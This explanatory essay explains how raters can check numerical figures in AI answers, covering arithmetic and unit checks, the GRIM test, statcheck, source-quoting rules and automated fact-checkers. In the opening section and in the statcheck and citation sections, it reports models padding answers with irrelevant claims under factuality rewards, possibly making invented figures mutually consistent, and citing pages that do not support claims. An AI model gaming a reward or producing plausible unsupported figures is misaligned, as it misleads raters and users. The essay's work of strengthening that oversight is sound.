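Models learn to pad their answers when the reward favours it. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for both the share and the number of its claims that web searches supported. The average number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 38.3 per answer, but an LLM judge preferred the new answers to the original model's only 36.9 percent of the time, because many of the added statements had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and adding many correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers also rewarded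 relevance, the judge preferred the trained model's answers 51.8 percent of the time.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a small model with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues'. They found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers, and the reward from Chen and colleagues' method rose with the number of such claims. This padding makes errors harder to find, though nothing in either study suggests that the models added it for that purpose.

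The rater can limit the damage while listing the figures. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and earns a perfect score for factual precision. It proposes counting only informative and distinct claims. A rater can also leave irrelevant or repeated figures out of the draw and give them no credit, so that figures about the history of the town's buses neither use up checks nor raise the score. Software that does this needs supervision. When Amatya and colleagues reviewed the claims that their automatic filter had removed as irrelevant, they endorsed only 55 percent of the removals on which they agreed with one another.

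### More checks or fewer figures

For figures that do belong in the answer, Bańka and Chudziak recommend either increasing the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the length of the answer. How far to go depends on the gain from accepting a clean answer, V, and the loss from accepting a faulty one, L. Accepting is worthwhile when the predictive value is at least L / (V + L). If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 0.8. The rater of the bus answer would need ten checks to reach it, which would take 33 minutes instead of 15. If the rater could make only four checks, the developer would have to limit the answer to eight figures.

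Adding more checks soon becomes impractical when a long answer may contain only one error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person who reviews a schedule with 100 requirements, drawing one at random each round and checking it correctly 90 percent of the time. The reviewer has a budget of 20 rounds but would need more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of wrongly accepting the schedule to 5 percent. Even with perfect checks and no repeats, the reviewer would have to check 95 of the 100 requirements.

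A cap helps most against padding. If cutting the bus answer in half also removed one of its two errors, the shorter answer would pass four checks with probability 0.60, about the same as before. Bańka and Chudziak found a similar pattern. When bad claims made up a fifth of the faulty answer at every length, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76 between 10 and 80 claims. Dilution is worst for answers that are mostly right, which good models tend to produce.

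The simulations follow the formula closely because they share its assumptions of random selection and perfect checks. The researchers also treated all claims as equally important and took them from benchmarks, so the results don't show how often real answers pass. Errors in real answers also tend to come in groups. If the diesel consumption in the bus answer were wrong, the litres used, the fuel bill and the energy saving would be wrong too. A rater choosing figures at random would then be more likely to pick a wrong one, but would accept it if they only redid the multiplication. To catch the error, the rater would have to check the consumption figure itself.

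## Checks that need no outside source

A rater can find some wrong figures without opening a browser, because they conflict with other figures in the same answer or with something the rater already knows. If redoing a calculation takes 15 seconds, the rater of the bus answer can redo all seven in under two minutes. That leaves about ten minutes for look-ups, enough for three instead of four.

People seldom notice such errors just by reading. Appelman, in *Numbers in News Articles*, tested 300 people with online news articles, and several struggled to recall or recognise the numbers and mathematical errors in them. Readers who thought they had seen an error rated the content and the source lower, whether or not the article contained one. A rater should therefore write down the calculation behind each objection, so that a vague suspicion doesn't lower a correct answer's score.

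The checks below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

### Sums, percentages and units

The quickest check is to add up the parts. The bus answer puts the extra purchase cost at $10 million and the chargers at $1.9 million, so a stated total of $12.9 million would be wrong. Small gaps can come from rounding. If an answer splits a budget into five shares and rounds each to a whole percentage, each can be off by up to half a point, so the total can be 98% or 102% without any mistake.

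To check a percentage, the rater has to find the two numbers behind it. Switching from diesel to electricity cuts the energy bill from $1.2 million to $360,000. That is a fall of $840,000, or 70 percent of the diesel bill. A model that divided by the electricity bill instead would get 233 percent, which must be wrong because a bill can't fall by more than 100 percent.

Percentage change and percentage-point change "get mixed up all the time," according to Jennifer LaFleur, an editor who has taught statistics for news stories, quoted in The Journalist's Resource's *4 Tips for Avoiding Math Errors When Reporting*. If diesel goes from 4 percent of the town's budget to 6 percent, its share has risen by 2 percentage points, or by 50 percent, so an answer that calls this a 2 percent rise is wrong.

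For units, it helps to write them beside the numbers and see whether they cancel. Kilometres a year times kilowatt-hours per kilometre gives kilowatt-hours a year, and multiplying by dollars per kilowatt-hour gives dollars a year:

2,000,000 × 1.2 × 0.15 = $360,000

The diesel calculation is easier to get wrong because consumption is in litres per 100 km. If a model fails to divide by 100, its answer will be 80 million litres a year instead of 800,000.

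Mixing time periods causes similar trouble. If the model subtracted a monthly electricity bill of $30,000 from the yearly diesel bill, the saving would be $1.17 million instead of $840,000. Kilowatts, which measure the rate of supply, are also easy to confuse with kilowatt-hours, which measure the amount. Over an eight-hour night, the 2.6-megawatt grid connection can deliver 20,800 kilowatt-hours, and the fleet uses about 6,600 on an average day. A 260-kilowatt connection would deliver less than a third of what the buses need.

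### Comparing a figure with something familiar

Judging whether a figure is the right size takes longer, because the rater has to think of a comparison. Few people know whether 80 million litres of diesel a year is a lot for a town's 40 buses, but it comes to about 5,500 litres per bus per day, far more than a bus's tank holds. The correct total gives 55 litres per bus per day. Similarly, 50,000 km a year is 137 km a day, a reasonable distance for a bus. If an error made it 500,000 km, the bus would have to average 57 km/h day and night.

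Scaling a number down helps because many people misjudge large ones. Nautilus' *How to Understand Extreme Numbers* (2017) describes a 2013 study by the psychologist David Landy and colleagues, who asked people to place large numbers on a line. About 35 percent of them spaced a million, a billion and a trillion equally. Many participants treated 980 million and 2 billion as nearly the same. A rater who thinks this way could easily miss that an answer says "billion" where it should say "million".

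For *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) had online workers write short comparisons, which they call perspectives, for numbers from news articles. The comparisons used ratios, ranks or a change of unit. In three randomised online experiments with more than 3,200 participants in total, the comparisons substantially improved people's ability to recall measurements they had read, estimate ones they had not, and detect errors in measurements the researchers had altered.

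A news item said that a storm had left a million people homeless in Honduras. Hollingworth's *BE Bites* gives the accompanying comparison, that a million is about 12 percent of the country's population. If a misprint had turned the figure into ten million, the same comparison would have given 120 percent, and readers could have rejected it without looking anything up.

Participants in these experiments received prepared comparisons, but a rater has to come up with one and might start from a wrong reference figure. The participants also were not professional raters judging AI answers. A comparison in the answer itself cannot replace the rater's own, because a model can calculate it from the same wrong number.

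The comparison can be rough. Microsoft describes a survey in which people compared countries with American states. Familiar states and simple multiples worked best, so "roughly twice the size of California" conveyed the area of Pakistan better than "five times larger than Georgia", even though the Georgia comparison is more accurate.

For money, an even simpler rule is to divide by the number of people concerned. *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* (Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues, 2023) tested this by dividing amounts by the US population and rounding to two significant digits, which turns $330 billion into about $1,000 per person. Participants acting as editors trying to make news articles more readable found the results, on average, about as helpful as comparisons that a system chose to suit each article from more than ten thousand reference items. The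 study didn't test whether the rule helps people catch errors, but it is quick to apply. In a town of 100,000 people, the $11.9 million extra for buses and chargers is $119 each.

Checking whether a number is roughly the right size catches only large errors. Most people would question an electric bus priced at $75,000, but few could say whether $750,000 or $675,000 was right.

### Could anyone have measured it?

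The last quick check is whether anyone could have measured the figure that precisely. According to the bus answer, maintenance costs were 23.7 percent lower in a neighbouring town's trial. Suppose the trial compared five electric buses with five diesel ones that together cost $100,000 a year to maintain. A tenth of a percentage point would then be $100, so replacing a single tyre could change the decimal. Such a trial could support "about a quarter" at most.

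Excess digits don't prove that a model invented the figure, since dividing one real bill by another also produces decimals. Occasionally, though, the digits make a figure impossible. If the answer said 23.7 percent of the town's 40 buses broke down last winter, that would be 9.48 buses, but nine buses would be 22.5 percent and ten would be 25 percent.

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nicholas Brown and James Heathers devised to find errors in psychology papers, applies the same reasoning to averages. Suppose a paper reports that 20 people rated something in whole numbers from 1 to 5, with a mean of 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 3.47 × 20 is 69.4. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45, and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No set of 20 ratings has a mean of 3.47, so either the mean or the number of people is wrong.

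To run the test, a rater follows these steps:

1. Multiply the reported mean by the number of responses.
2. Take the whole numbers just below and just above the result.
3. Divide each by the number of responses and round to as many decimals as the answer gives.
4. If neither matches the reported mean, the mean is impossible.

The test is strongest for small groups. With n responses, the possible means are 1/n apart, so for 20 people only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur. Someone who made up the decimals at random would fail the test 80 percent of the time. With 50 people, the failure rate would be 50 percent. With 100 or more people, every two-decimal ending can occur, so the test can't detect anything.

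A rater can also raise false alarms by applying GRIM to the wrong kind of average. If each person's score is itself the mean of five questions, 20 people supply 100 responses, and 3.47 becomes possible. The test doesn't work for quantities such as weight or time, which need not be whole numbers. Programs also round differently. A total of 66 from 16 people gives exactly 4.125, which some round to 4.12 and others to 4.13, so the rater should accept both.

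The arithmetic in the GRIM test is easy, but finding the inputs can be hard. For a student thesis, Pleunes built a tool that used an AI model to extract means and sample sizes from papers, and it caught few of the real inconsistencies. The necessary details were often in different parts of the text, and the model often couldn't tell whether the test applied. GRIM is mostly useful to a rater when an answer gives a mean and the number of respondents together.

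### Recomputing p-values

Researchers have run another consistency check on a much larger scale with statcheck, a free program that tests p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. They normally report the p-value with a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Anyone can recompute the p-value from those two numbers.

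Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on articles from eight major journals. The program converts each article to plain text, finds results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. They extracted 258,105 p-values from 16,695 articles. Half of these articles contained at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic and degrees of freedom. One in eight had a mismatch that changed whether the result counted as significant.

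These more serious mismatches were more common among results reported as significant, which could mean that authors were biased towards the findings they wanted.

The program allows for rounding. One example in the study is a test statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom and a reported p-value below 0.05. Recalculation gives 0.055, which looks like an error. But an author could have rounded 2.05 down to 2.0, and 2.05 gives 0.0498, so the program accepts the result.

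A rater should also allow for rounding before calling figures inconsistent. Suppose that, according to an answer, electric buses cost "about $12 million" more, save "about $0.8 million a year" and pay for themselves in 14 years. Dividing 12 by 0.8 gives 15, but the unrounded figures could give anything from 13.5 years (11.5 / 0.85) to 16.7 (12.5 / 0.75), so the 14-year figure is consistent with the other two.

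To see how reliable the program was, Nuijten and colleagues compared it with an earlier search by hand through 49 articles.

| | Search by hand | statcheck |
|---|---|---|
| p-values found | 1,148 | 775 |
| Inconsistent | 49 (4.3%) | 56 (7.2%) |
| Inconsistent and changing the conclusion | 10 (0.9%) | 8 (1.0%) |

The program missed about a third of the results, mostly because they were in tables or had another number in the middle. It also raised more alarms. Eleven came from p-values printed as .000, which the program treats as errors because a p-value can't be exactly zero. Another 11 came from p-values that authors had properly adjusted for running several tests.

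Even a real mismatch is weak evidence that someone made up the numbers. A critique of the program, *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker for statistical results* (2024), describes errors in copying numbers from statistical software as the most likely cause.

A rater also cannot tell from a mismatch alone which number is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues point out that, without the raw data, it is often impossible to tell whether the error is in the test statistic, the degrees of freedom or the p-value. Similarly, if the bus answer said that 40 buses costing $250,000 more each would add $12 million, the mistake could be in the multiplication, the price difference or the size of the fleet. The rater can mark the three figures as inconsistent and, if the recommendation depends on them, use a look-up to find out which is wrong.

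Checking a paper with statcheck takes seconds, according to the London School of Economics' *statcheck: a spellchecker for statistics* (2018), and two leading psychology journals had by then made it a standard part of peer review. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) compared more than 7,000 articles, containing 147,000 statistics, from two journals that had adopted statcheck and two similar ones that had not, before and after its introduction. Inconsistencies, including those that changed whether a result was significant, fell considerably faster in the journals using statcheck.

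The researchers call this preliminary support. Journals were not randomly assigned to use the program, so other changes at those journals may have contributed. An author can also satisfy the program by correcting a p-value without making the study any sounder, and a language model could learn to make its figures consistent with each other whether or not they are true.

### Figures that agree but are wrong

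The bus answer passes every arithmetic check despite its two wrong figures, and more detail could make the invented one look more credible. Suppose the model added that maintenance in the neighbouring town had fallen from $38,000 to $29,000 per bus. That is a fall of 23.7 percent, so a rater who did the division would find that the numbers agreed and might trust the saving more. But there was no trial, and the model would have invented all three numbers. GRIM has the same weakness, since anyone who makes up 20 whole-number ratings and averages them correctly will get a possible mean.

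Passing a check is useful evidence only if a wrong figure would probably have failed. Suppose half of the means in a set of answers are invented, each supposedly from 20 people, and all the real ones pass GRIM. If the model picked the decimals of the invented means at random, only a fifth would pass, and a pass would raise the probability that a mean was real from 50 percent to 83 percent (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1)). If the model calculated them from invented ratings, they would all pass, and the probability would stay at 50 percent. A rater should therefore count a failed check against the answer but treat a passing figure as unconfirmed.

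A misattributed figure can pass these checks just as easily. The 310 km given as the winter range applies only to mild weather, but nothing else in the answer shows this. Multiplying it by 1.2 kilowatt-hours per kilometre implies a battery of 372 kilowatt-hours, a believable size for a city bus. Errors of this kind may be common. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that about four in five unsupported figures in a sample of AI-written research papers were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

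## Requiring a source for every figure

No arithmetic would have exposed the wrong winter range in the bus answer. The manufacturer's specification sheet would have, but the rater would first have to find the sheet. A developer can shift that work to the model by requiring three things with each figure:

1. a source that the rater can open
2. the passage in that source that contains the figure, copied word for word
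3. the thing, date and unit that the figure refers to

A figure that is missing even one of these earns no credit, but the rater doesn't call it false. Whether to take points off as well is a separate decision.

Requiring only a link would not catch most misattributed figures. Most of the unsupported figures that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found were real values from the agent's own files, so the agent could have cited a genuine file for them. If the agent puts the passage next to a statement of what the figure refers to, the rater can compare the two.

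| Figure in the bus answer | Source and passage | What the passage refers to | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 per electric bus | Manufacturer's price list: "12-metre electric, $750,000" | Current list price of one bus, in US dollars | Yes |
| Winter range of 310 km | Specification sheet: "Range up to 310 km at 20 °C" | Distance on one charge in mild weather, in km | No |
| Maintenance costs 23.7 percent lower | None | Nothing | No |

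The rater can see the fault in the second row by reading the passage. The rater gives no credit for the maintenance saving, which no search could refute, and does not use up a check on it.

### Early systems that quoted their evidence

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could quote useful extracts, which the software stored with the page's title and domain. Raters saw these extracts along with the answer and judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim. They did not have to research the claims independently, which the researchers thought would be "difficult and subjective".

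In the full procedure, raters read an answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, did the same for a second answer, and then said which answer was better. Unsupported information came first in the list of criteria. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, even with the evidence supplied. Training used only the final preference, so a rater who marked a claim as unsupported but still preferred the answer containing it rewarded that claim.

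*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system from DeepMind called GopherCite. The software let the model quote only text that appeared in a retrieved document, so it couldn't invent a quotation. Raters could also judge support faster from a specific passage than they could have from a link to a whole page. They could mark an answer as supported only if the evidence convinced them that the whole answer was true. If they needed more information, or happened to know that the answer was false, they had to mark it unsupported. Raters found the answers both plausible and supported for 80 percent of factual questions and 67 percent of questions asking for an explanation.

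Developers now use similar rules with LLM judges. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, a judge reads an answer sentence by sentence and decides which sentences need a citation. Any sentence that introduces a number needs one, and scores zero for citation recall without one. Under another prompt, the judge checks whether the cited extract is relevant, and can accept it if it supports "some key points" of the statement. A sentence with one wrong figure could pass that test, so a judge that applies the sourcing rule should have to find the figure itself in the extract.

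### How often citations hold up

Some of the pages that models cite don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web addresses from the answers of ten models and research agents. Depending on the model, 5 to 18 percent did not open, and 3 to 13 percent also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The models probably invented the addresses that had no copy, though the archive is incomplete and a few may once have been real. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing links, the share of dead links in those models' answers fell below 1 percent.

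A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and used an LLM judge to compare each cited claim with its page. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims. Part of the shortfall may come from the method, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and the judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

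More searching made the citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages almost as often as before, so a rater who only glanced at the pages would not have noticed the decline.

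Figures do worse than other claims when checked against their cited sources. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four research agents write investment reports on large American companies, then checked the reports' numeric and descriptive claims separately against the cited pages.

| Research agent | Numeric claims per report | Numeric claims supported | Descriptive claims supported |
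|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18.7 | 84.9% | 89.4% |
| Perplexity | 20.6 | 73.7% | 88.7% |
| Gemini | 22.3 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Grok | 15.7 | 50.2% | 61.9% |

At these rates, a report from the OpenAI agent contains about three figures that its sources don't support, and a report from Grok about eight. Some of these figures may be correct, because the unsupported share includes claims whose links were dead or too general to verify them. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The gap between numeric and descriptive claims seems more likely to last, since it appeared in all four agents.

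Hirsch, Wan and colleagues give a reason to ask for the passage as well as the link in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). They studied three open-source research systems in which one component searches the web, another writes notes on the results, and a third assembles the report. They compared each component's output with the material it had received. Between 47 and 71 percent of the sentences in the research notes had a fault, such as an invented detail or a missing citation. Two of the systems also copied extracts word for word. Only 4 to 6 percent of those extracts had a fault, and in every case the fault was that necessary context had been left out. Summaries of a single document had faults in only 1 to 15 percent of sentences, so the risk seems greatest when a model combines several sources.

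### Readers trust citations they don't open

Citing a source makes an answer look better, whether or not anyone reads the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five. For some of those who saw citations, the researchers replaced the real links with random ones from other participants' questions.

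Answers without citations averaged 7.73 for trust, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making them random lowered it by 0.27. That leaves random citations 0.13 points ahead of none, but each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true difference may well be zero. Ding and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even random citations increase trust.

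Participants received 1,976 answers with at least one citation and checked a citation in only 193 of them, or 9.8 percent. A check meant moving the mouse over the citation number, which displayed the web address, so the share of answers for which they opened and read a cited page cannot be higher. People who checked tended to trust the answer less, though they may have checked because they already had doubts.

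A much larger experiment gives better evidence on false links. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 people to represent US adults. Participants read AI-generated search results on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control, and rated their accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. The researchers randomly chose who saw reference links, and whether those links were valid or were broken, wrong or invented.

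Links raised trust equally whether or not they were valid, although participants could have clicked them to check. The effect varied by subject and was statistically clear for only three of the nine questions, those on inflation, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police. People without a college degree responded more strongly to links than people with one.

Sources can also make people more careful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a chatbot's answers, some of them wrong. When the answers came with clickable sources, participants relied less on the wrong ones and more on the correct ones. This may differ from Li and Aral's result because Kim and colleagues' participants had to settle on an answer, which the sources could help them do, while Li and Aral's only had to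 give their impression of a text.

Invented sources will probably raise the score if the instructions ask for an overall impression, but a rater who is asked whether a particular passage contains a particular figure has to open the cited page.

### What it takes to check a sourced figure

The sourcing rule therefore helps only if someone or something opens the source. If nobody does, training rewards the model for attaching sources, and an invented source earns as much as a real one. For each figure chosen for checking, the rater should:

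1. Open the source.
2. Search the page for the quoted passage.
3. Read the sentences around it, along with any table heading or footnote.
4. Compare the thing, date and unit with what the answer says.

Searching for the quoted passage exposes invented quotations, such as the ones full of statistics that misled a rater in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Comparing the figure with the passage exposes a misattributed figure. Reading the surrounding text guards against the missing context that Hirsch and colleagues found in copied extracts. For instance, the specification sheet might give "310 km" in a table and the temperature in a footnote. Software can open links and search for passages in every answer, and some tools try to trace figures to their evidence.

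The benefit depends on how much time the supplied passage saves. The table applies the earlier formulas for random checks to the bus answer, with its 20 figures, two errors and 12 minutes for checks. It assumes that all the figures have sources, that each check is accurate, and that half of all answers contain no errors.

| Time per check | Checks | Chance of missing both errors | Predictive value of a pass |
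|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 4 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 2 minutes | 6 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 1 minute | 12 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

One minute per figure may be optimistic. WebGPT's raters had the extracts in front of them and still needed ten minutes to compare two fairly short answers, although they also had to judge relevance and coherence. A developer can time a few dozen checks before deciding how many to require.

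### Proof-Carrying Numbers

When a figure comes from a database, software can compare the numbers too. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a way to do this at the World Bank, which publishes statistics on most countries. It works as follows:

1. A user asks a question, and a retrieval program fetches the relevant database entries. Each entry has an identifier and states what was measured, for which country and year, with the value and unit.
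2. The language model writes an answer and attaches an entry's identifier to each number it takes from the data.
3. A separate program, the verifier, looks up the entry and compares its value with the number in the answer.
4. The display shows a mark beside each number that matches and a warning beside each one that doesn't. A number without an identifier gets no mark.

The developer or the data provider decides how close the match has to be. There are four policies, and a developer can allow several at once.

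| Policy | Database value | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: the values are equal | 5.7 | "5.7" | "6" |
| Rounded: the values agree after rounding, here to whole numbers | 5.7 | "6" | "5" |
| Alias: the values are equal after an approved change of scale | 2,400,000 | "2.4 million" | "2.5 million" |
| Tolerance: the value is within a margin, here 5 percent, and has a word such as "about" | 5.7 | "about 5.5" | "5.5" |

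Solatorio's main example is economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, which was 5.7 percent. Suppose the model writes "6" and attaches the right identifier. If the policy allows rounding to whole numbers, the verifier rounds 5.7 to 6 and marks the number as verified. If the policy allows rounding only to one decimal, the verifier compares 6.0 with 5.7 and shows a warning. If the model writes "6", or even the correct "5.7", without an identifier, the number stays unmarked. Solatorio suggests exact matching for drug doses, one decimal for economic growth, and "about" with a margin for journalism.

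The rounding policy has a loophole. As Solatorio defines it, the verifier rounds both numbers before comparing them. Under the whole-number policy, "6.4 percent" would also pass, since 6.4 rounds to 6. A developer could close the loophole by rounding only the database value and requiring the number in the answer to equal the result.

Exact matching can be too strict. In a demonstration, the database held the growth rate as 5.69201612823412. The model sensibly wrote 5.69 percent, but the verifier displayed a warning because it was set to exact matching.

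Every marked number is guaranteed to match a database entry under the chosen policy. A model can't fake the mark by writing a tick or the word "verified", because the display adds marks based only on the verifier's comparison. Solatorio does not claim that the database is right or that the reasoning around the number is sound. The verifier also doesn't check words. In the demonstration, the model described the growth rate as "projected", although it wasn't labelled a projection in the retrieved entry.

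The verifier doesn't test whether the entry fits the sentence either. If the model wrote that Indonesia's economy grew by 5.7 percent and attached the Philippine entry, the numbers would agree and the figure would get its mark. A reader could find the mistake in the details behind the mark, but Ding and colleagues' participants looked at a web address for fewer than one in ten answers with citations. In a rating process, someone still has to compare the sentence with the country, year and unit in the entry.

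Solatorio has not tested the marks with users and leaves this to future work, along with the risk that people will take a mark as a guarantee of the whole answer. Early experiments suggested that models attach identifiers reasonably often after prompting or light retraining, but the paper gives no rate. The method covers only figures in a structured database, which would exclude the town's electricity contract and the quote for its chargers. It doesn't yet handle ratios, totals or other calculated values.

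### Estimates and calculations

Any sourcing rule is hard to apply to calculated values. The bus answer's energy saving of $840,000 a year is correct, but no document contains it. A rater who applied the rule literally would discount this useful figure, and training would then discourage the model from doing arithmetic for the user.

The remedy is to accept a calculation in place of a source, provided that the answer shows the working and each input has a source of its own:

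- Distance: 40 buses × 50,000 km = 2,000,000 km a year
- Diesel: 2,000,000 km × 0.4 litres per km × $1.50 per litre = $1,200,000
- Electricity: 2,000,000 km × 1.2 kWh per km × $0.15 per kWh = $360,000
- Saving: $1,200,000 − $360,000 = $840,000

The figures here all come from six sourced inputs, and the rater can redo the sums in about a minute. An input without a source loses its credit, and so does every figure that depends on it. If the price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour had no source, for example, the rater would discount the electricity bill and the saving but could still credit the diesel bill.

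An estimate usually depends on at least one input that nobody has measured. The answer should label that input as an assumption, explain why it is reasonable, and show how the estimate changes if it is wrong. The bus answer could have called maintenance savings uncertain and given the payback time with no saving and with a 25 percent saving. The rater could then credit both calculations without accepting that either saving is likely.

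Requiring a source for every figure is a demanding standard. Haque and colleagues used an LLM judge to score investment reports on whether their assumptions were explicit, justified, specific and tested against alternatives. On a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), the four research agents averaged between 1.45 and 2.00, and reports by professional analysts averaged 1.91. If a developer introduced the rule suddenly, many competent answers would probably fail it, so the instructions to the model should state it and include an example.

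Some figures need no source. WebGPT's raters accepted common knowledge without a source, but people differ about what is common knowledge, and a plausible invented figure can feel familiar. A narrower exemption would cover only definitions, such as the number of metres in a kilometre, and figures the user supplied. If the council had said in its question that it owned 40 buses, the model could use that number without citing a source.

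A rater should try a link by hand before treating it as dead. Rao and colleagues' link-testing tool could not classify 10 to 20 percent of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors or required payment. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89 percent were live or merely blocked. A figure whose source is behind a paywall remains unconfirmed, but someone with a subscription can check it if the conclusion depends on it.

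### Weak pages

A figure can also match its source and still be wrong because the source is wrong. Menick and colleagues warned that not all claims with supporting evidence are true, and GopherCite relied on whatever pages the search engine returned. WebGPT's instructions favoured reliable sources, but when asked whether making a wish after a dream would bring success, the model answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

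Newer models cite weak pages too. In a test with expert-written questions, Rao and colleagues found that 18.2 percent of GPT-5.1's citations led to Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post, compared with less than 1 percent for the other two models. A Reddit post may show what bus drivers complain about, but it is poor evidence of a national accident rate.

For each source, the rater can ask whether the publisher measured the figure or copied it. A transport agency's accounts are better evidence of its maintenance costs than a news article that mentions them, and an article that links to the accounts is better than one that doesn't. The rule can require the original record where one is available. It can also deny credit to figures from anonymous posts and advertising, except for facts a seller would know, such as its own list price.

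Models may also learn to choose favourable sources. Nakano and colleagues cautioned that their procedure rewarded models for picking references that raters would find convincing, even if other evidence contradicted them. If five trials of electric buses had found maintenance savings of between 5 and 25 percent, an answer that quoted only the 25 percent would satisfy the sourcing rule. They suggest debate as one remedy, with models looking for evidence both for and against a claim. It takes less work to require a second source for the few figures on which the conclusion depends, and to check that it didn't take its number from the first.

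## Checking figures with software and AI assistance

A rater who needs a minute for each sourced figure can check 12 of the 20 in the bus answer. Software can attempt all 20. A developer can let it give the verdicts, or have it collect evidence and leave the verdicts to the rater. Either way, most tools go through four steps:

1. Extract the figures from the answer, each with enough words to show what it refers to.
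2. Find evidence for each figure, on the web or in files that the developer supplies.
3. Compare the value and its context with the evidence.
4. Report the figure as supported, refuted or unknown.

*FASTFACT* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that checks the claims in long answers. A language model extracts the claims and judges each one from memory. If it assigns a high enough probability to its verdict, the tool accepts the verdict without a search. For the other claims, the tool downloads whole web pages and gives the most relevant parts to a language model, which can also answer "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". The tool's labels matched those of human annotators exactly for 85.3 percent of claims.

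A model can judge an answer from memory without searching, but this works poorly for figures because the checking model may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer.

### Figures that lose their context

Errors can enter at the first step, when software extracts claims from an answer. Wan and colleagues reviewed the 57 claims that an older tool, SAFE, had extracted from a 19-sentence answer, and found fault with 39 of them. Some repeated other claims, some were opinions, and some no longer made clear what subject or time they referred to.

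Missing context is especially harmful when checking figures. If a tool shortens "the winter range is 310 km" to "the range is 310 km", the manufacturer's specification sheet supports the shortened claim, and the tool accepts 310 km as the winter range when it isn't. Older tools also tended to read only the search engine's snippet of each page, which averaged 24 words, compared with about 7,000 for the full page. A snippet can easily include "310 km" but leave out "at 20 °C".

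Fact-checking tools often miss the relevant evidence when they search for it. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) introduces QuanTemp++, a collection of 165,700 pieces of evidence and about 15,000 numerical claims from fact-checking websites. The collection excludes fact-checkers' own articles and anything published after the claim, since a tool could otherwise succeed just by finding someone else's verdict.

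Searching for the claim itself returned 32 percent of the relevant evidence in the first ten results. Queries based on the fact-checkers' written explanations returned 54 percent, but a new claim has no such explanation yet. Methods that split the claim into smaller questions without using those explanations found 31 or 32 percent.

Better searches improved the verdicts only slightly. V and colleagues used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to true, false and conflicting claims, so a model can't do well by always guessing "false". A model scored 50.7 with no evidence, 55.3 with evidence from the plain search, and 58.9 with evidence from the best queries. The researchers think the models had trouble interpreting numbers in the evidence, such as ranges and thresholds. The models were small and older, and a current one would probably use the same evidence better.

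### Comparing the numbers

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested the comparison separately by giving models both the claim and the evidence. They altered the numbers in true claims from an earlier version of the same collection. Some alterations kept the claim true, and others made it false. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for two of the models, which received instructions but no examples.

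| Change to a true claim | Correct verdict | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | 76% | 83% |
| Rounded, such as "about 1000 dollars" for 1,025 | True | 75% | 61% |
| Turned into a range that includes the number | True | 73% | 44% |
| Replaced with a random number of the same length | False | 89% | 97% |
| Changed and written in words | False | 86% | 84% |
| Made negative | False | 33% | 55% |
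| Digits hidden behind # signs | False | 20% | 26% |

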